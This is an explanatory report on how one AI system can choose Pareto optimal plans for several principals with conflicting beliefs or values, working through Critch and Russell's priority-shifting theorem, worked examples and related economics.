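# Resolving planning disagreements among several people served by one AI system

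## What does the research direction propose, and why would one AI system serve several people?

Resolving planning disagreements is the AI safety problem of how one AI system can find a plan that several people will accept when their beliefs or values stay in conflict. Suppose two towns get their power from one plant and buy one AI system to run it. The hill town's council expects a hard winter and wants the system to hold fuel in reserve. The harbour town's council expects a mild winter and wants the system to burn the fuel now and keep bills low. After months of talks, neither council has changed its position, and the system cannot carry out both plans.

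*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) is the May 2020 survey that gave the problem its name. The survey covers 29 directions for AI research and how each might affect the risk of human extinction. Resolving planning disagreements is Direction 24. Andrew Critch worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, and David Krueger worked at the Mila institute in Montreal. They focused on extinction because it is fairly concrete and because people who agree on little else agree that it would be bad. They do not argue that it is likely, and they do not rank the directions. Their examples of work that institutions may want to oversee together include power distribution and health research, where privacy rules for patients are hard to negotiate.

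### The basic terms

A *principal* is a person or institution on whose behalf an AI system acts (Critch and Krueger write "stakeholder"). The two councils are principals. Each has a *utility function*, a set of numbers representing how much it values each outcome, and a *prior*, the probabilities it assigns before the system starts observing the world.

The two councils can have the same values and still disagree because their forecasts differ. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both score a winter with a fuel reserve at 5, whatever the weather, and a winter without one at 10 if it is mild and 0 if it is hard. The hill council puts the chance of a hard winter at 70 per cent, and the harbour council puts it at 20 per cent. Burning the fuel now therefore has an expected score of 0.3 × 10 = 3 for the hill council and 0.8 × 10 = 8 for the harbour council, against 5 for keeping it, so only the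 harbour council wants to burn it. They could also agree on the forecast and disagree because their values differ. For example, the harbour council might care more about its shipyard than about warm schools in the hills. A *planning disagreement* is a conflict over what the shared system should do, whether it comes from different forecasts, different values, or both.

The councils have to agree on a *policy*, a complete rule for what the system does after every possible history of observations and actions. For example, it specifies how much fuel to burn on a cold day in January, given all the weather and fuel use up to then. A policy is *Pareto optimal* when nobody can improve it for one principal without making another worse off, each judging by their own beliefs before the system starts. A policy that left a third of the fuel unused would not be Pareto optimal, since both councils would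 expect to gain from using it. But Pareto optimality doesn't settle whether to burn fuel or save it, because each council expects to be worse off if the other gets its way.

### Delegation, and where Direction 24 belongs

Critch and Krueger describe people as delegating tasks to AI systems. They classify cases by the number of human principals and the number of systems, in that order. Single/single delegation has one principal and one system, single/multi has one principal and several systems, multi/single has several principals and one system, and multi/multi has several of each. The two councils and their plant are a case of multi/single delegation.

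Each of these four cases involves three human abilities. *Comprehension* is understanding how a system works and what it will do. *Instruction* is conveying what it should do. *Control* is keeping or regaining hold of the situation when comprehension and instruction fail, for instance by cutting the power. The 29 directions fall into the grid as follows.

| | Comprehension | Instruction | Control |
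|---|---|---|---|
| Single/single | 1–5 | 6–8 | 9–12 |
| Single/multi | 13–16 | 17–20 | none |
| Multi/single | 21 | 22–24 | 25 |
| Multi/multi | 26 | 27 | 28–29 |

Direction 24 belongs under multi/single instruction because the councils have no single instruction to give their system, even if they understand it perfectly well and can switch it off.

"Alignment" is the more usual word for getting a system to do what people want, but Critch and Krueger avoid it as their organising idea because its meaning is fairly clear only with one person and one system. With two councils, a system that burned the fuel would serve the harbour and fail the hills, and no further fact about the system settles whether that counts as aligned. Several systems add another ambiguity, because each might serve its own principal well while together they do something nobody wanted. Principals can more easily agree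 on what would be terrible, so for the most powerful systems Critch and Krueger define only *mis*alignment, with human survival as the threshold. Talking about delegation also keeps the responsibility with people, who can hand a task to a machine without supposing that it has a point of view.

An institution can count as one principal in this scheme if it is united and organised enough for a system to treat it as a single person. Critch and Krueger leave open when an institution meets that condition, and much of the dispute over Direction 24 depends on the answer.

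### From one principal to several

Most technical safety research up to 2020 dealt with one person and one AI system. Critch and Krueger doubt that this arrangement would last long. Their *multiplicity thesis* holds that soon after someone learns to delegate effectively to one powerful system, other people will have incentives to gain a share of control over it, and its creators or other institutions will have incentives to reproduce its capabilities.

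An AI system with one principal can come to have several in two ways. First, outsiders who see how much the system can do will want to own it or help direct it. Second, the creators, who used to act as one principal, can disagree about what to do with the system once it works and the stakes are higher. They may never have discussed this before, because they were unsure they would succeed or did not know how the system would turn out.

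The thesis does not show that people will *share* systems, because the same incentives also favour copying. Creators can sell further copies, rival groups can rebuild the system, and a town that dislikes the joint plan could buy a system of its own. Multi/single delegation therefore needs some further reason to last. Sometimes the task itself requires sharing, since two towns on a single grid cannot run it by two plans at once. Critch gave two more reasons in a podcast interview with Filan (2020): it is fairer to share a very powerful technology, and people who can share a thing do not have to fight over it. Those are reasons why sharing would be good, but whether anyone will choose it depends partly on how well a shared system works, which this kind of research might improve.

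On the view that Critch and Krueger call optimistic, this work does not need doing in advance, because people and institutions with good single/single methods will coordinate by ordinary, non-technical means. For example, scientists discovered in 1973 that certain gases damage the ozone layer, and by 1987 governments had signed the Montreal Protocol to ban them. The engineers who govern the internet's basic protocols have also managed for decades without a formal hierarchy. A pessimist can point to 6 May 2010, when trading algorithms from competing firms produced the stock market "flash crash", or to the First World War, in which armies faced machine guns and mustard gas with outdated tactics. Critch and Krueger add a thought experiment in which, ten years from now, half of all people can think a thousand times faster than today. Science might speed up, and so might pollution and attempts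 to seize power.

They judge it wise to think in technical detail about delegation among many people and many AI systems before the world becomes unstable enough to need the answers. They present this as a value judgement and don't predict which view will prove right. They add that pessimism is most useful when it leads people to prevent the outcomes they expect.

This is a reasonable argument for preparing, but a rather indirect one for Direction 24 in particular. The flash crash came from many systems with separate owners, whereas Direction 24 concerns one system with many principals, which might even be a remedy. The connection is Critch and Krueger's expectation that progress on multi/single delegation will help with the harder multi/multi case.

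A few months later, Critch (2020) scored existing fields of research in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, warning that the scores were entirely subjective. For helpfulness to existential safety, he gave 7 out of 10 to computational social choice, which studies algorithms for turning many people's preferences into one group decision, and 6 to fairness in machine learning. Both are multi/single areas. Preference learning, the study of how a system can learn what a person wants, got 1. He reasoned that companies will pay for preference learning anyway to sell products and advertisements, and that progress there mostly brings powerful systems into use sooner. He valued social choice because he thought the public will come to demand that AI companies answer to society, and that a company finds it harder to call a demand impossible once researchers have published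 a way to meet it. Direction 24 has no score of its own because the post covers only fields where groups were already at work. The scores don't simply rise with the number of principals, since interpretability, a single/single area, got 8.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, questioned this ordering in the comments on Critch's post. He wrote that if researchers solve the single/single problem, there are obvious default ways to serve many people. Firms and governments can use the same methods as individuals, and systems that each represent one person can interact through markets and democracies. He agreed that institutions need improvement, but doubted that computer scientists were the best people to improve them, and he asked which risks technical research would address. Critch replied that stronger individual agency does not automatically make a society healthier. He thought that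 systems that serve their users faithfully but are not visibly fair to everyone else would give people more to fight about and so increase the danger.

On Christiano's default route, the two towns' councils form a joint board, which votes and then instructs the system as a single principal. That works as long as the losing side stays on the board. Direction 24 matters when the losing side would leave or would never have joined. Neither man offered data on how common such cases will be.

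### What the direction asks for

Critch and Krueger introduce Direction 24 with the example of a company whose directors have reached an impasse over its priorities. The company may drift, split or close. A good chief executive finds a plan that partly addresses every director's concerns, and the directors accept it without changing their minds. Company bylaws serve a similar purpose, since founders can adopt standard rules, including rules for how a director leaves after a quarrel, long before they know what the quarrel will be about. The research aims to develop an AI component that helps a group find such plans.

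In his answer to Filan, Critch argues that the plan should be Pareto optimal because this helps the principals reach agreement. Each principal has a *walk-away value*, which is what they expect to get without a joint agreement, and will refuse any plan they expect to be worse. A mediator can only guess at these values. If the mediator could improve the plan for one council without making it worse for the other but doesn't, the plan may fall below the first council's walk-away value, and the deal would collapse needlessly. Critch does not present Pareto optimality as a full account of what the principals owe each other.

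Critch and Krueger argue that if several parties cannot easily share control of one AI system, each has a reason to build its own first, to influence how people first use the technology, and teams in a hurry cut back on safety. A system that accepts beliefs and values from several users would weaken that motive. Shared oversight might also restrain risk-taking, because a group that may be willing to endanger the public for its own cause cares less about another group's cause, and both groups would suffer from a disaster. Critch and Krueger also acknowledge that companies that share control may collude, and that a committee can slide into groupthink or leave no member clearly responsible.

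The example of a race also shows how Direction 24 differs from Direction 23, which is about moderating disagreements of belief. Suppose that two teams each think their own approach is safer and more likely to succeed. Under Direction 23, a trusted service helps them find out who is right. If they come to agree on who would probably win, they can merge, with somewhat more influence for the likely winner. Some theory supports this hope. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two ideally rational reasoners who start from the same prior, and have common knowledge of each other's current probabilities, must hold the same ones. But Critch told Filan that the shared prior is extremely unrealistic for real people, who differ in genes, culture and education. If moderation fails, each team may still think it has a 70 per cent chance of winning. Their expected shares then add up to 140 per cent of the prize,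 so no simple split can give both what they expect, and the only reason left to make a deal is to avoid the costs and dangers of the race. Direction 24 addresses this situation and takes the conflicting beliefs as given.

The other neighbouring research directions address different problems. Direction 22 is about modelling how a committee deliberates, so that a system can fill in details the members would have settled in a longer meeting. Direction 25 gives each principal a way to stop the system from operating, in the simplest case by requiring all their passwords before it runs. Such a veto protects a council from a plan it hates, but the towns still need a plan, and the plant stands idle if the councils use their vetoes too freely.

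Critch and Krueger divide Direction 24 into three subproblems. For conflicts of preference, they suggest an approach from the economist John Harsanyi, which assigns a weight to each principal's utility function and chooses the policy with the highest weighted total. Someone still has to set the weights, and the two towns could need another year of meetings to agree on them.

A second subproblem is to reward principals for engaging with the system. A council may keep quiet about a disagreement for fear that it will offend others, or that they will punish it for an odd preference or exploit a mistaken belief it holds. Critch and Krueger want procedures under which nobody regrets having spoken honestly, as in certain auctions, and they mention private reports to the system as one possibility.

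The remaining conflicts are about beliefs, and Harsanyi's sum is harder to apply to them. To compare burning with saving, the system needs a probability for a hard winter, and the councils disagree on it. If the system used one council's figure or an average, it would judge the plan by odds that at least one council rejects. Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell worked out in 2017 what form a policy must take to be Pareto optimal when each principal judges by their own prior. The weights in such a policy do not stay fixed.

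## How should one system weigh people who disagree about the facts?

If the two councils agreed about the weather and differed only in what they value, the system could rank plans by a weighted sum of their utilities. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, showed that a group must rank gambles this way, with the same weights for every gamble, if the group and its members all rank gambles by expected utility and the group follows its members whenever they all agree. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty*, add that the weights mean little until somebody settles the scale of each utility function. If the harbour council multiplied all its scores by ten, its preferences would stay the same, but an unchanged weight would give it ten times the influence.

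Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, use an example about fruit to explain why the value for the group is the sum of the values for its members. One person likes apples best, another likes strawberries best, and both like coconuts least. In a joint coin toss, heads gives both people their favourite and tails gives both a coconut. In a separate toss, heads gives the apple lover an apple and the other person a coconut, while tails gives the strawberry lover a strawberry and the other person a coconut. Each person has an even chance of their favourite in both tosses, so neither prefers one toss to the other, and the group must be indifferent too. If two coconuts count as zero for the group, then pleasing both people at once must be worth as much as pleasing the first alone plus pleasing the second alone.

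The argument holds only if both people agree that the coin is fair. If the strawberry lover thinks it lands heads nine times in ten, they much prefer the joint toss, and the group no longer has a reason to be indifferent.

Philippe Mongin proved in 1995 that no choice of weights solves this problem. As Mongin and Pivato present his result, if two principals differ in both their probabilities and their utilities, no joint ranking that uses one set of probabilities and one utility function can respect everything they agree on. Suppose the winter can only be hard or mild. The group's expected utility has two terms, one for each kind of winter. A weighted sum of the two councils' expected utilities has four, one for each council in each kind of winter. The four terms reduce to two for every possible plan only if the councils share their probabilities or their utilities, or if one council has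 no weight.

### A bet on the colour of a cake

*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) and *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) show what the principals lose by insisting on fixed weights. In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. It can split the cake in half or give all of it to one of them. Each gets a utility of 0 from no cake, 20 from half and 30 from the whole, and neither cares what colour it is. Alice is 90 per cent sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will be green. They know each other's opinions and have stopped changing their minds.

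Suppose they tell the robot to give the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Alice and Bob each expect 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27. Splitting the cake is worth only 20 to each, so both prefer the bet.

A robot with fixed weights cannot carry it out. It looks at the cake, then picks the division with the highest weighted total. With a weight of r on Alice and 1 − r on Bob, giving Alice everything scores 30r, giving Bob everything scores 30(1 − r), and splitting scores 20 whatever r is. None of these totals depends on the colour. Giving Bob everything scores highest when r is below 1/3, and giving Alice everything scores highest when r is above 2/3.

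| Fixed weight on Alice | What the robot does | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Gives Bob everything | 0 | 30 |
| Exactly 1/3 | Splits, or gives Bob everything | 20 at most | 20 at least |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | Splits | 20 | 20 |
| Exactly 2/3 | Splits, or gives Alice everything | 20 at least | 20 at most |
| Above 2/3 | Gives Alice everything | 30 | 0 |

When two options have equal scores, a robot could use the cake's colour to choose between them. At a weight of 1/3, for example, it might split a red cake and give Bob a green one. But the best Alice can do at that weight is a split every time, which is worth 20 to her. (If q is the probability that the robot gives Bob everything, Alice gets 20 when q = 0, which both 2017 papers misprint as q = 1.) In every row of the table, at least one of Alice and Bob expects less than the 27 that the bet offers.

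### Why the weights move

Direction 24 draws on the theorem in these papers for conflicts of belief. The theorem gives the form of every Pareto optimal policy for principals with different priors. Critch and Russell prove it for two principals and note that essentially the same proof works for more.

Each principal has a model of the system's task, which covers the states the world might be in, how the system's actions change them, and what the system would observe in each. Such a model, together with a utility function, is called a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). Alice's and Bob's models must have the same possible actions, possible observations and number of steps, but can differ in everything else. The proof also assumes that the principals have common knowledge of the policy and of each other's priors.

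Each policy can be plotted as a point, with the utility Alice expects on one axis and the utility Bob expects on the other, each by their own beliefs. The system can choose randomly between two policies at the start, so every point on the straight line between them is also available. The points therefore form a convex shape. A Pareto optimal policy lies on the shape's upper right edge, and a straight line can be drawn through any point on that edge with the whole shape on one side. The slope of this line gives a weight for each person, and the policy maximises the weighted sum of their expected utilities.

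These weights look like Harsanyi's, but they apply to complete policies, which each principal judges before the system starts. By contrast, the robot that failed with the cake applied its weights again after looking.

If Alice's weight is zero, a policy can maximise the weighted sum without being Pareto optimal in the usual sense, because it can waste something that she wants and Bob doesn't. Critch's first paper therefore uses a looser definition, under which a policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy is better for *both* principals. The two definitions give the same policies when both weights are positive.

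The next step replaces the two principals with a single imaginary decision problem. It begins with a coin toss that the system never sees. The coin lands on Alice with a probability equal to her weight, and otherwise on Bob. The world then works as the selected person believes, and that person's utility function determines the score. A policy's expected score is therefore Alice's weight times the utility she expects, plus Bob's weight times the utility he expects. This is the sum from the picture, so a policy that is best for the imaginary problem is also Pareto optimal for Alice and Bob, apart from the exception about zero weights.

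The coin helps because everyone knows how to solve a problem with one hidden fact. The system updates the probability of the fact by Bayes' rule as observations come in. If Alice thought the observations likely and Bob thought them unlikely, the coin probably landed on Alice. At each step, the system should then choose the action x that maximises

w₁ · P₁(o | a) · E₁[U₁ | h, x] + w₂ · P₂(o | a) · E₂[U₂ | h, x]

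The symbols with a 1 belong to Alice and those with a 2 to Bob.

- w₁ and w₂ are the starting weights. Neither is negative, and they add up to 1.
- o stands for all the system's observations so far, a for all its past actions, and h for the two together.
- P₁(o | a) is the probability that Alice's prior gives to those observations if the system takes those actions.
- U₁ is Alice's utility function, and E₁[U₁ | h, x] is the utility she expects, by her own model and given h, if the system now does x and follows the policy from then on.

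The system can solve this backwards, choosing the last action for every possible history, then the action before it, and so on. Alice's current weight is w₁P₁ divided by w₁P₁ + w₂P₂. If Alice and Bob have the same beliefs, P₁ always equals P₂, so the two cancel and her weight stays fixed. Both expectations then use the same probabilities, and the objective reduces to Harsanyi's fixed sum.

In the cake example with equal starting weights, a red cake raises Alice's weight from 0.5 to 0.9. This is above 2/3, so she gets the whole cake. A green cake raises Bob's weight by the same amount, so he gets the whole cake. The robot carries out this bet for any starting weight on Alice between 2/11 and 9/11.

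The system can now compare plans without the two councils agreeing on the probability of a hard winter. With equal weights, burning the fuel now scores 5.5, the average of the councils' scores of 3 and 8, which is higher than the score of 5 for keeping it. The hill council thought a hard winter 70 per cent likely and the harbour council 20 per cent. But if the winter turns out hard, the hill council's weight rises to 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78, giving it more say over what the plant does next. After a mild winter, its weight would fall to about 0.27.

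Giving better forecasters more weight can look like a judgment that they have better values. Critch discusses that reading and finds it a bit unnatural, because it relies on a fictional coin that ties how the world works to what anyone ought to want. Alice's preferences don't become more worthy when the cake is red. She and Bob each accepted a smaller share in the case they thought unlikely in return for a larger share in the case they expected.

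The theorem also doesn't tell Alice and Bob which starting weights to choose. A robot that always gives Alice the whole cake is Pareto optimal, but Bob would never agree to buy it. Even the right weights can leave two policies tied. At a starting weight of exactly 2/11 on Alice, the bet (27 for each) ties with a policy that splits a red cake and gives Bob a green one (18 for Alice and 29 for Bob). If Alice's walk-away value is 20, she would refuse the second policy, although it satisfies the formula. Critch lists this as a problem for later work and suggests changing the utility functions very slightly to remove such ties.

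He also considers the assumption of common knowledge critical. If Alice knows that Bob has seen the bakery's order book, his confidence should change her mind, and she might offer him some of her weight in return for a look at the book. The theorem applies only after such exchanges are finished.

### Weaker disagreements and longer runs

In the cake example, Alice and Bob disagree so sharply that one observation settles everything. A milder example, constructed for this report, shows the weights changing more gradually. The robot sees two independent signals before it divides the cake, each red or green. Alice gives red a 60 per cent probability each time, Bob gives green 60 per cent, and their starting weights are equal.

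One red signal raises Alice's weight to 0.6. If the robot had to act then, it would still split the cake, because 0.6 is below 2/3. A second red signal raises her weight to 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or about 0.69, so the robot gives her the whole cake. Likewise, two green signals give Bob the whole cake. One signal of each color returns the weights to 0.5, so the robot splits the cake.

Alice gives two reds a probability of 0.36 and a mixed result 0.48. She therefore expects 0.36 × 30 + 0.48 × 20 = 20.4, compared with 20 from always splitting the cake, and Bob expects the same. Betting the whole cake on a single signal would be worth only 0.6 × 30 = 18 to each. With these weights, a Pareto optimal policy bets only when the evidence is strong enough for both to expect a gain, and that gain is small.

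The shifts can add up if the system runs for a long time. Each red signal multiplies the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so after ten more reds than greens, Alice's weight would be about 0.98. Economists had already found the same arithmetic in markets. *The Market Organism* (Blume and Easley, 2006) models traders who bet on a long series of random events and never revise their beliefs. In its leading example, the traders have logarithmic utility and are equally patient, so each event multiplies the ratio of two traders' shares of wealth by the ratio of the probabilities they gave it.

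If red in fact comes up 55 per cent of the time, both of them are wrong, but Alice's weight still tends towards 1 because she is closer. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, prove that in any Pareto optimal allocation in their model, only beliefs and patience determine which consumers keep a share in the long run. A shared AI system could likewise end up serving almost only one of its principals if they keep making different predictions. If they instead learn from the system's observations and come to make similar predictions, new observations hardly change the ratio and the weights settle down. Whether anyone should agree to such a bet is a separate question.

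### The frozen lake experiment

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built a small system that follows the theorem. They used a two-goal version of FrozenLake, a grid world from the OpenAI Gym library in which an agent moves north, south, east or west towards a goal. Principal 1 wants the agent to reach goal 1 and believes that every move succeeds. Principal 2 wants it to reach goal 2 and believes that the lake is slippery, so that each move has a 0.2 probability of landing the agent on an unintended neighbouring square.

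The agent's best move depends on its position and the current weights. Because the weights can take any value between 0 and 1, Desai and colleagues computed the policy with point-based value iteration, which works out good actions at a sample of possible weights, using 331 sample points. They then placed the agent in a world where every move succeeds, as Principal 1 believes.

At first it headed for goal 2, in the top right corner. By the ninth frame it had made eight successful moves in a row, and it turned down towards goal 1. Principal 1 had given those eight successes a probability of 1, and Principal 2 had given them 0.8 to the eighth power, or about 0.17, so the evidence favoured Principal 1 by a factor of about 6. If the two principals had started with equal weights, Principal 1's weight would then be about 0.86.

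In the slippery world, the agent's first move failed. Principal 1 had given this no chance of happening, so their weight fell to zero and the agent headed for goal 2. The weight could never have recovered, because multiplying zero by later evidence still gives zero. Under this rule, a principal who claims to be certain can lose all their weight after a single observation. Principal 1 would have kept some weight by allowing even a 1 per cent chance of slipping.

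Desai and colleagues also estimated how much reward the losing principal still expected as each run went on, because a principal who expects nothing more from the system may be tempted to stop cooperating. At every step of both runs, they ran 100 simulations from the agent's current position and weights, in the world as the losing principal believed it to be, and averaged the rewards. In the world without slips, Principal 2's expectation stayed high until the ninth frame and fell sharply when the agent turned away from goal 2. In the slippery world, Principal 1 lost hope straight after the first slip. The loser may therefore have little warning, though the experiment measured only expectations and gave principals no way to stop cooperating.

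The agent did what the theorem predicts, which is a useful but limited check on the method. Reviewers for the NIPS conference (2018) pointed out that the grid had very few states and the agent could see exactly where it was, although the theory covers worlds that an agent can only partly observe. One asked for more experiments, in settings with hidden information. Another objected that the method requires principals to state their beliefs exactly, which they may be unable or unwilling to do.

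A third reviewer disputed the name. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and reward which actions work. Here the designers supply both models in advance and the system calculates what to do, so the work is a kind of planning under uncertainty. Desai and colleagues kept the name "negotiable reinforcement learning" and describe the hidden coin as a general version of a construction from Bayesian reinforcement learning. Their agent does learn which principal predicts better, but it has to start with a complete model of the world from each principal.

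## Should people accept a plan that works like a bet between them?

Alice and Bob both prefer the bet on the cake's colour to an even split, and a system that follows Critch's theorem would carry it out. Plans of this kind are much older than shared AI systems, and economists have argued for decades about whether people are wise to accept them.

### What economists already knew

Wilson (1967), in *A Pareto-Optimal Dividend Policy*, worked out a Pareto-optimal policy over time for a group whose members assess probabilities differently, but only for an easily solved special case. A year later, he gave a general theory of such groups, which he called syndicates. The members of a syndicate must make a joint decision under uncertainty and then divide the payoff.

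An example in Amershi and Stoeckenius (1981), *Wilson's Theory of Syndicates Revisited*, comes very close to Critch's formula. Two members have logarithmic utility, so each doubling of a share adds the same amount of value. One efficient rule then divides the payoff in proportion to the probability each member assigned to the actual outcome. With these utilities and equal weights, Alice and Bob would split a red cake nine to one in Alice's favour and a green one nine to one in Bob's. The two members also choose between ventures as one person with the average of their beliefs would. If one of them has a square-root utility function instead, no single person's beliefs and values can reproduce the group's choices.

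Blume and Easley applied the same idea to long sequences of events. Their condition for an efficient allocation multiplies each trader's fixed welfare weight by the probability the trader gave to the history so far. This is the product of w and P in Critch's formula. Economists therefore knew about priority shifting by 2006, although neither 2017 paper covers syndicates or markets in its review of related work.

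Critch and Russell added a system that acts. Blume and Easley's traders divide a given quantity of one good and cannot affect which events occur. A shared AI system sees only part of its world, its actions affect what happens next, and the people it serves may care about things that can't be divided.

### Agreement for opposite reasons

In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) describes a poor country that could get a free bridge to a richer neighbour. One group expects the neighbour's goods and people to pour in and end the old way of life, and would welcome that. The other group loves the old way of life and expects the bridge to be convenient but to bring too little traffic to threaten it. Both groups want the bridge. Mongin argues that this gives an international organisation no reason to pay for it, because the groups' reasons conflict and their shared preference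 is not itself a reason. He calls such agreement *spurious unanimity*, though it is not a reason to refuse the bridge either.

The cake bet has the same structure as his formal example. The reverse bet would give Bob the cake if it is red and Alice the cake if it is green. Alice and Bob each expect 27 from the original bet and 3 from the reverse, so both prefer the original. Neither is being irrational, but their reasons differ. Alice expects the cake to be red, Bob expects it to be green, and each wants to be the one who gets it.

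Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, turn this complaint into a test. They start with two mathematically identical trades. In one, a person who prefers apples swaps fruit with a person who prefers bananas. In the other, Ann thinks there is a 2/3 chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, Bill thinks the chance is 1/3, and they bet a dollar each. Nobody has a reason to talk the first pair out of their trade, because tastes cannot be mistaken, but Ann and Bill cannot both be right about the probability.

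Their test, the *no-betting criterion*, sets two conditions for a change of plan. Everyone affected must prefer the change given their own beliefs, and there must be some single belief, which nobody has to hold, under which they would all still prefer it. For example, an inventor who gives her start-up a 90 per cent chance of success can promise half the profit to an investor who gives it 30 per cent and puts up the money. Both would still want the deal if the investor shared her estimate, because it spreads a risk that she doesn't want to bear alone.

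The cake bet fails when the alternative is an even split. For a shared probability p of red, Alice gains only if 30p is more than 20, so p must be above 2/3. Bob gains only if 30(1 − p) is more than 20, so p must be below 1/3. No value of p satisfies both. In *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs*, Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues (2014) propose a stricter test, under which everyone must gain according to each person's actual belief. The bet also fails this test, because by Alice's belief Bob can expect only 3.

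Gilboa and colleagues themselves point out that the looser test can approve a plan because of a belief that could justify it but that nobody involved holds. Suppose Abigail is certain of one outcome and Bart of another, and each wants to invest in a joint project because it pays them well in the outcome they expect. The project passes the test because it would pay both of them well in a third outcome, even though both rule that outcome out. Agreeing on a range of probabilities doesn't solve the problem either. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) gives an example in which two politicians accept the same set of possible probabilities and still reach a consensus for conflicting reasons.

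For shared AI systems, the best reply is that the alternative to the bet may not be an even split. In the example of the two AI teams, each puts its chance of winning the race at 70 per cent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that winning is worth 100, losing is worth 0, and the expense and danger of racing take 10 off each team's result. The teams could merge with equal shares, or they could merge and give control to whichever team's approach does better in joint trials, assuming the trials favour the team that would have won the race.

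| | What each team expects by its own belief | What each would expect if both put the odds at 50 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 60 | 40 |
| Merger with equal shares | 50 | 50 |
| Merger that works like a bet | 70 | 50 |

Both teams would rather race than merge with equal shares, but both prefer the bet to the race. The bet also passes the no-betting test here, because under any shared belief each team keeps the same chance of winning and saves the 10. It even passes the stricter test. This is the case Critch cares about, where a plan that appeals to each side keeps them from building rival systems. The objection of spurious unanimity is stronger when the principals would cooperate anyway and are only choosing between a bet and a safer plan.

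Whether people are betting what is their own also matters. Mongin's argument concerns an outside observer who wants to know what is best for society. He treats the right of a people to carry out their unanimous decisions as a separate matter, and doesn't think that spurious agreement calls it into question. So Alice and Bob can bet their own cake if they like. But while Gilboa and colleagues can imagine someone defending a person's right to trade on their own beliefs, they can't imagine the same defence for a financial institution that manages other people's money. The two councils are in a similar position to that institution, since they would be betting with their residents' heating.

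### Can well-informed people go on disagreeing?

Bob's confidence can be evidence for Alice, as with the bakery's order book. Mongin gives an example of how much an opinion alone can reveal. In an urn, one ball in ten is white and the rest are black. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. Each then states the probability that the number of white balls drawn is even (none or two). Someone who drew a black ball will say 90 per cent, and someone who drew a white one will say 10 per cent.

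If both say 10 per cent, anyone who hears both answers can work out that both balls were white, so the number is certainly even. Once the two people hear each other's answers, they both become certain of this. A shared system that used only their first answers would still plan as if the chance were 10 per cent. Priority shifting would not correct the mistake, because neither person had predicted better than the other.

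By Aumann's theorem, ideally rational people with a shared prior must end such exchanges in agreement. The proof depends on *common knowledge*, which means that both know each other's probabilities, both know that both know them, and so on without end. Suppose Alice and Bob had common knowledge that her probability is 90 per cent and his is 10. In every situation consistent with that common knowledge, Alice's evidence leads her to 90 per cent, so the average over all those situations is also 90 per cent. The same reasoning for Bob gives 10 per cent. A shared prior gives only one average, so the two figures cannot differ.

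Critch and Russell avoid this conclusion by allowing different priors. The theorem assumes that people no longer want to update on each other's opinions. If they are ideal reasoners, any remaining dispute must then be about how to interpret the evidence. In a footnote, Critch and Russell relax this assumption and require only that the system cannot mediate the dispute.

In practice, people keep disagreeing about probabilities. Gilboa and colleagues point to the huge volume of trade in financial markets and to betting on horses and elections. They also argue that nobody can establish the probability of a war in the Middle East next year as one can for tosses of a fair coin. But they concede that people who notice such disagreements should perhaps trust their own probabilities less.

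This evidence is weaker support for different priors than it may seem. Traders seldom explain their reasons to each other, so the size of markets is weak evidence of which disagreements would remain if they did. The councils talked for months, but each may have withheld some of its forecasts. Before betting, the councils should find out whether they are in the position of the two people at the urn. Critch suggests that each principal could state their belief as a function of the other's, so that the system can look for a pair of beliefs that fits both statements. There may be several such pairs, and he leaves open how to choose between them.

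### Which Pareto optimal plan?

Even a robot that always favours Alice is Pareto optimal, so the theorem alone is not enough for two principals. Critch lists six gaps, from what he considers the least difficult to the most.

1. A plan may leave a principal below their walk-away value.
2. When several plans tie, the formula cannot aim at a particular one.
3. Principals may want to trade information before they settle on a policy.
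4. The system has to learn their beliefs and values, because people can rarely write these down.
5. They may misreport them.
6. The model places the system outside the world it acts in, although others might copy or simulate it, and this could leave it open to extortion.

One reviewer of the 2018 paper by Desai and colleagues doubted that people would insist on Pareto optimality, writing that in practice they often seem to prefer a fair plan to an efficient one that is unfair to them. Better starting weights partly answer this objection, since equal weights give Alice and Bob a bet worth 27 to each. But the bet is fair only in expectation, because once they see the cake, one of them gets all of it and the other gets nothing. If they mind this, their utility functions should include it. Neither would want the bet if going without while the other eats the whole cake were worth less than −70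 to the loser, instead of 0.

Someone still has to choose the starting weights. The mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for problems of this kind in 1950. Let x and y be what Alice and Bob expect from a plan, each by their own beliefs, and let d₁ and d₂ be their walk-away values. Nash's rule is to choose the plan with the largest product of gains:

(x − d₁)(y − d₂)

Nash proved that no other rule meets four conditions. The chosen plan is Pareto optimal, principals in identical positions get identical treatment, the units of utility don't affect the choice, and removing plans that weren't chosen doesn't change the result. The condition about units removes a difficulty with Harsanyi's weights. If Bob multiplied all his scores by ten, every product would also be ten times as large, and the same plan would win.

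If Alice and Bob both have a walk-away value of 0, the rule selects the bet. Suppose instead that Alice's walk-away value is 24 and Bob's is still 0. The bet then gives Alice a gain of 3 and Bob a gain of 27, for a product of 81. A plan that gives Alice a red cake and splits a green one is worth 29 to her and 18 to Bob, so the product of their gains is 5 × 18 = 90. The best choice is a lottery at the start, with a three-quarters chance of this second plan and a one-quarter chance of the bet. Alice's expected value is 28.5 and Bob's is 20.25, so the product of their gains is 4.5 × 20.25, or about 91.

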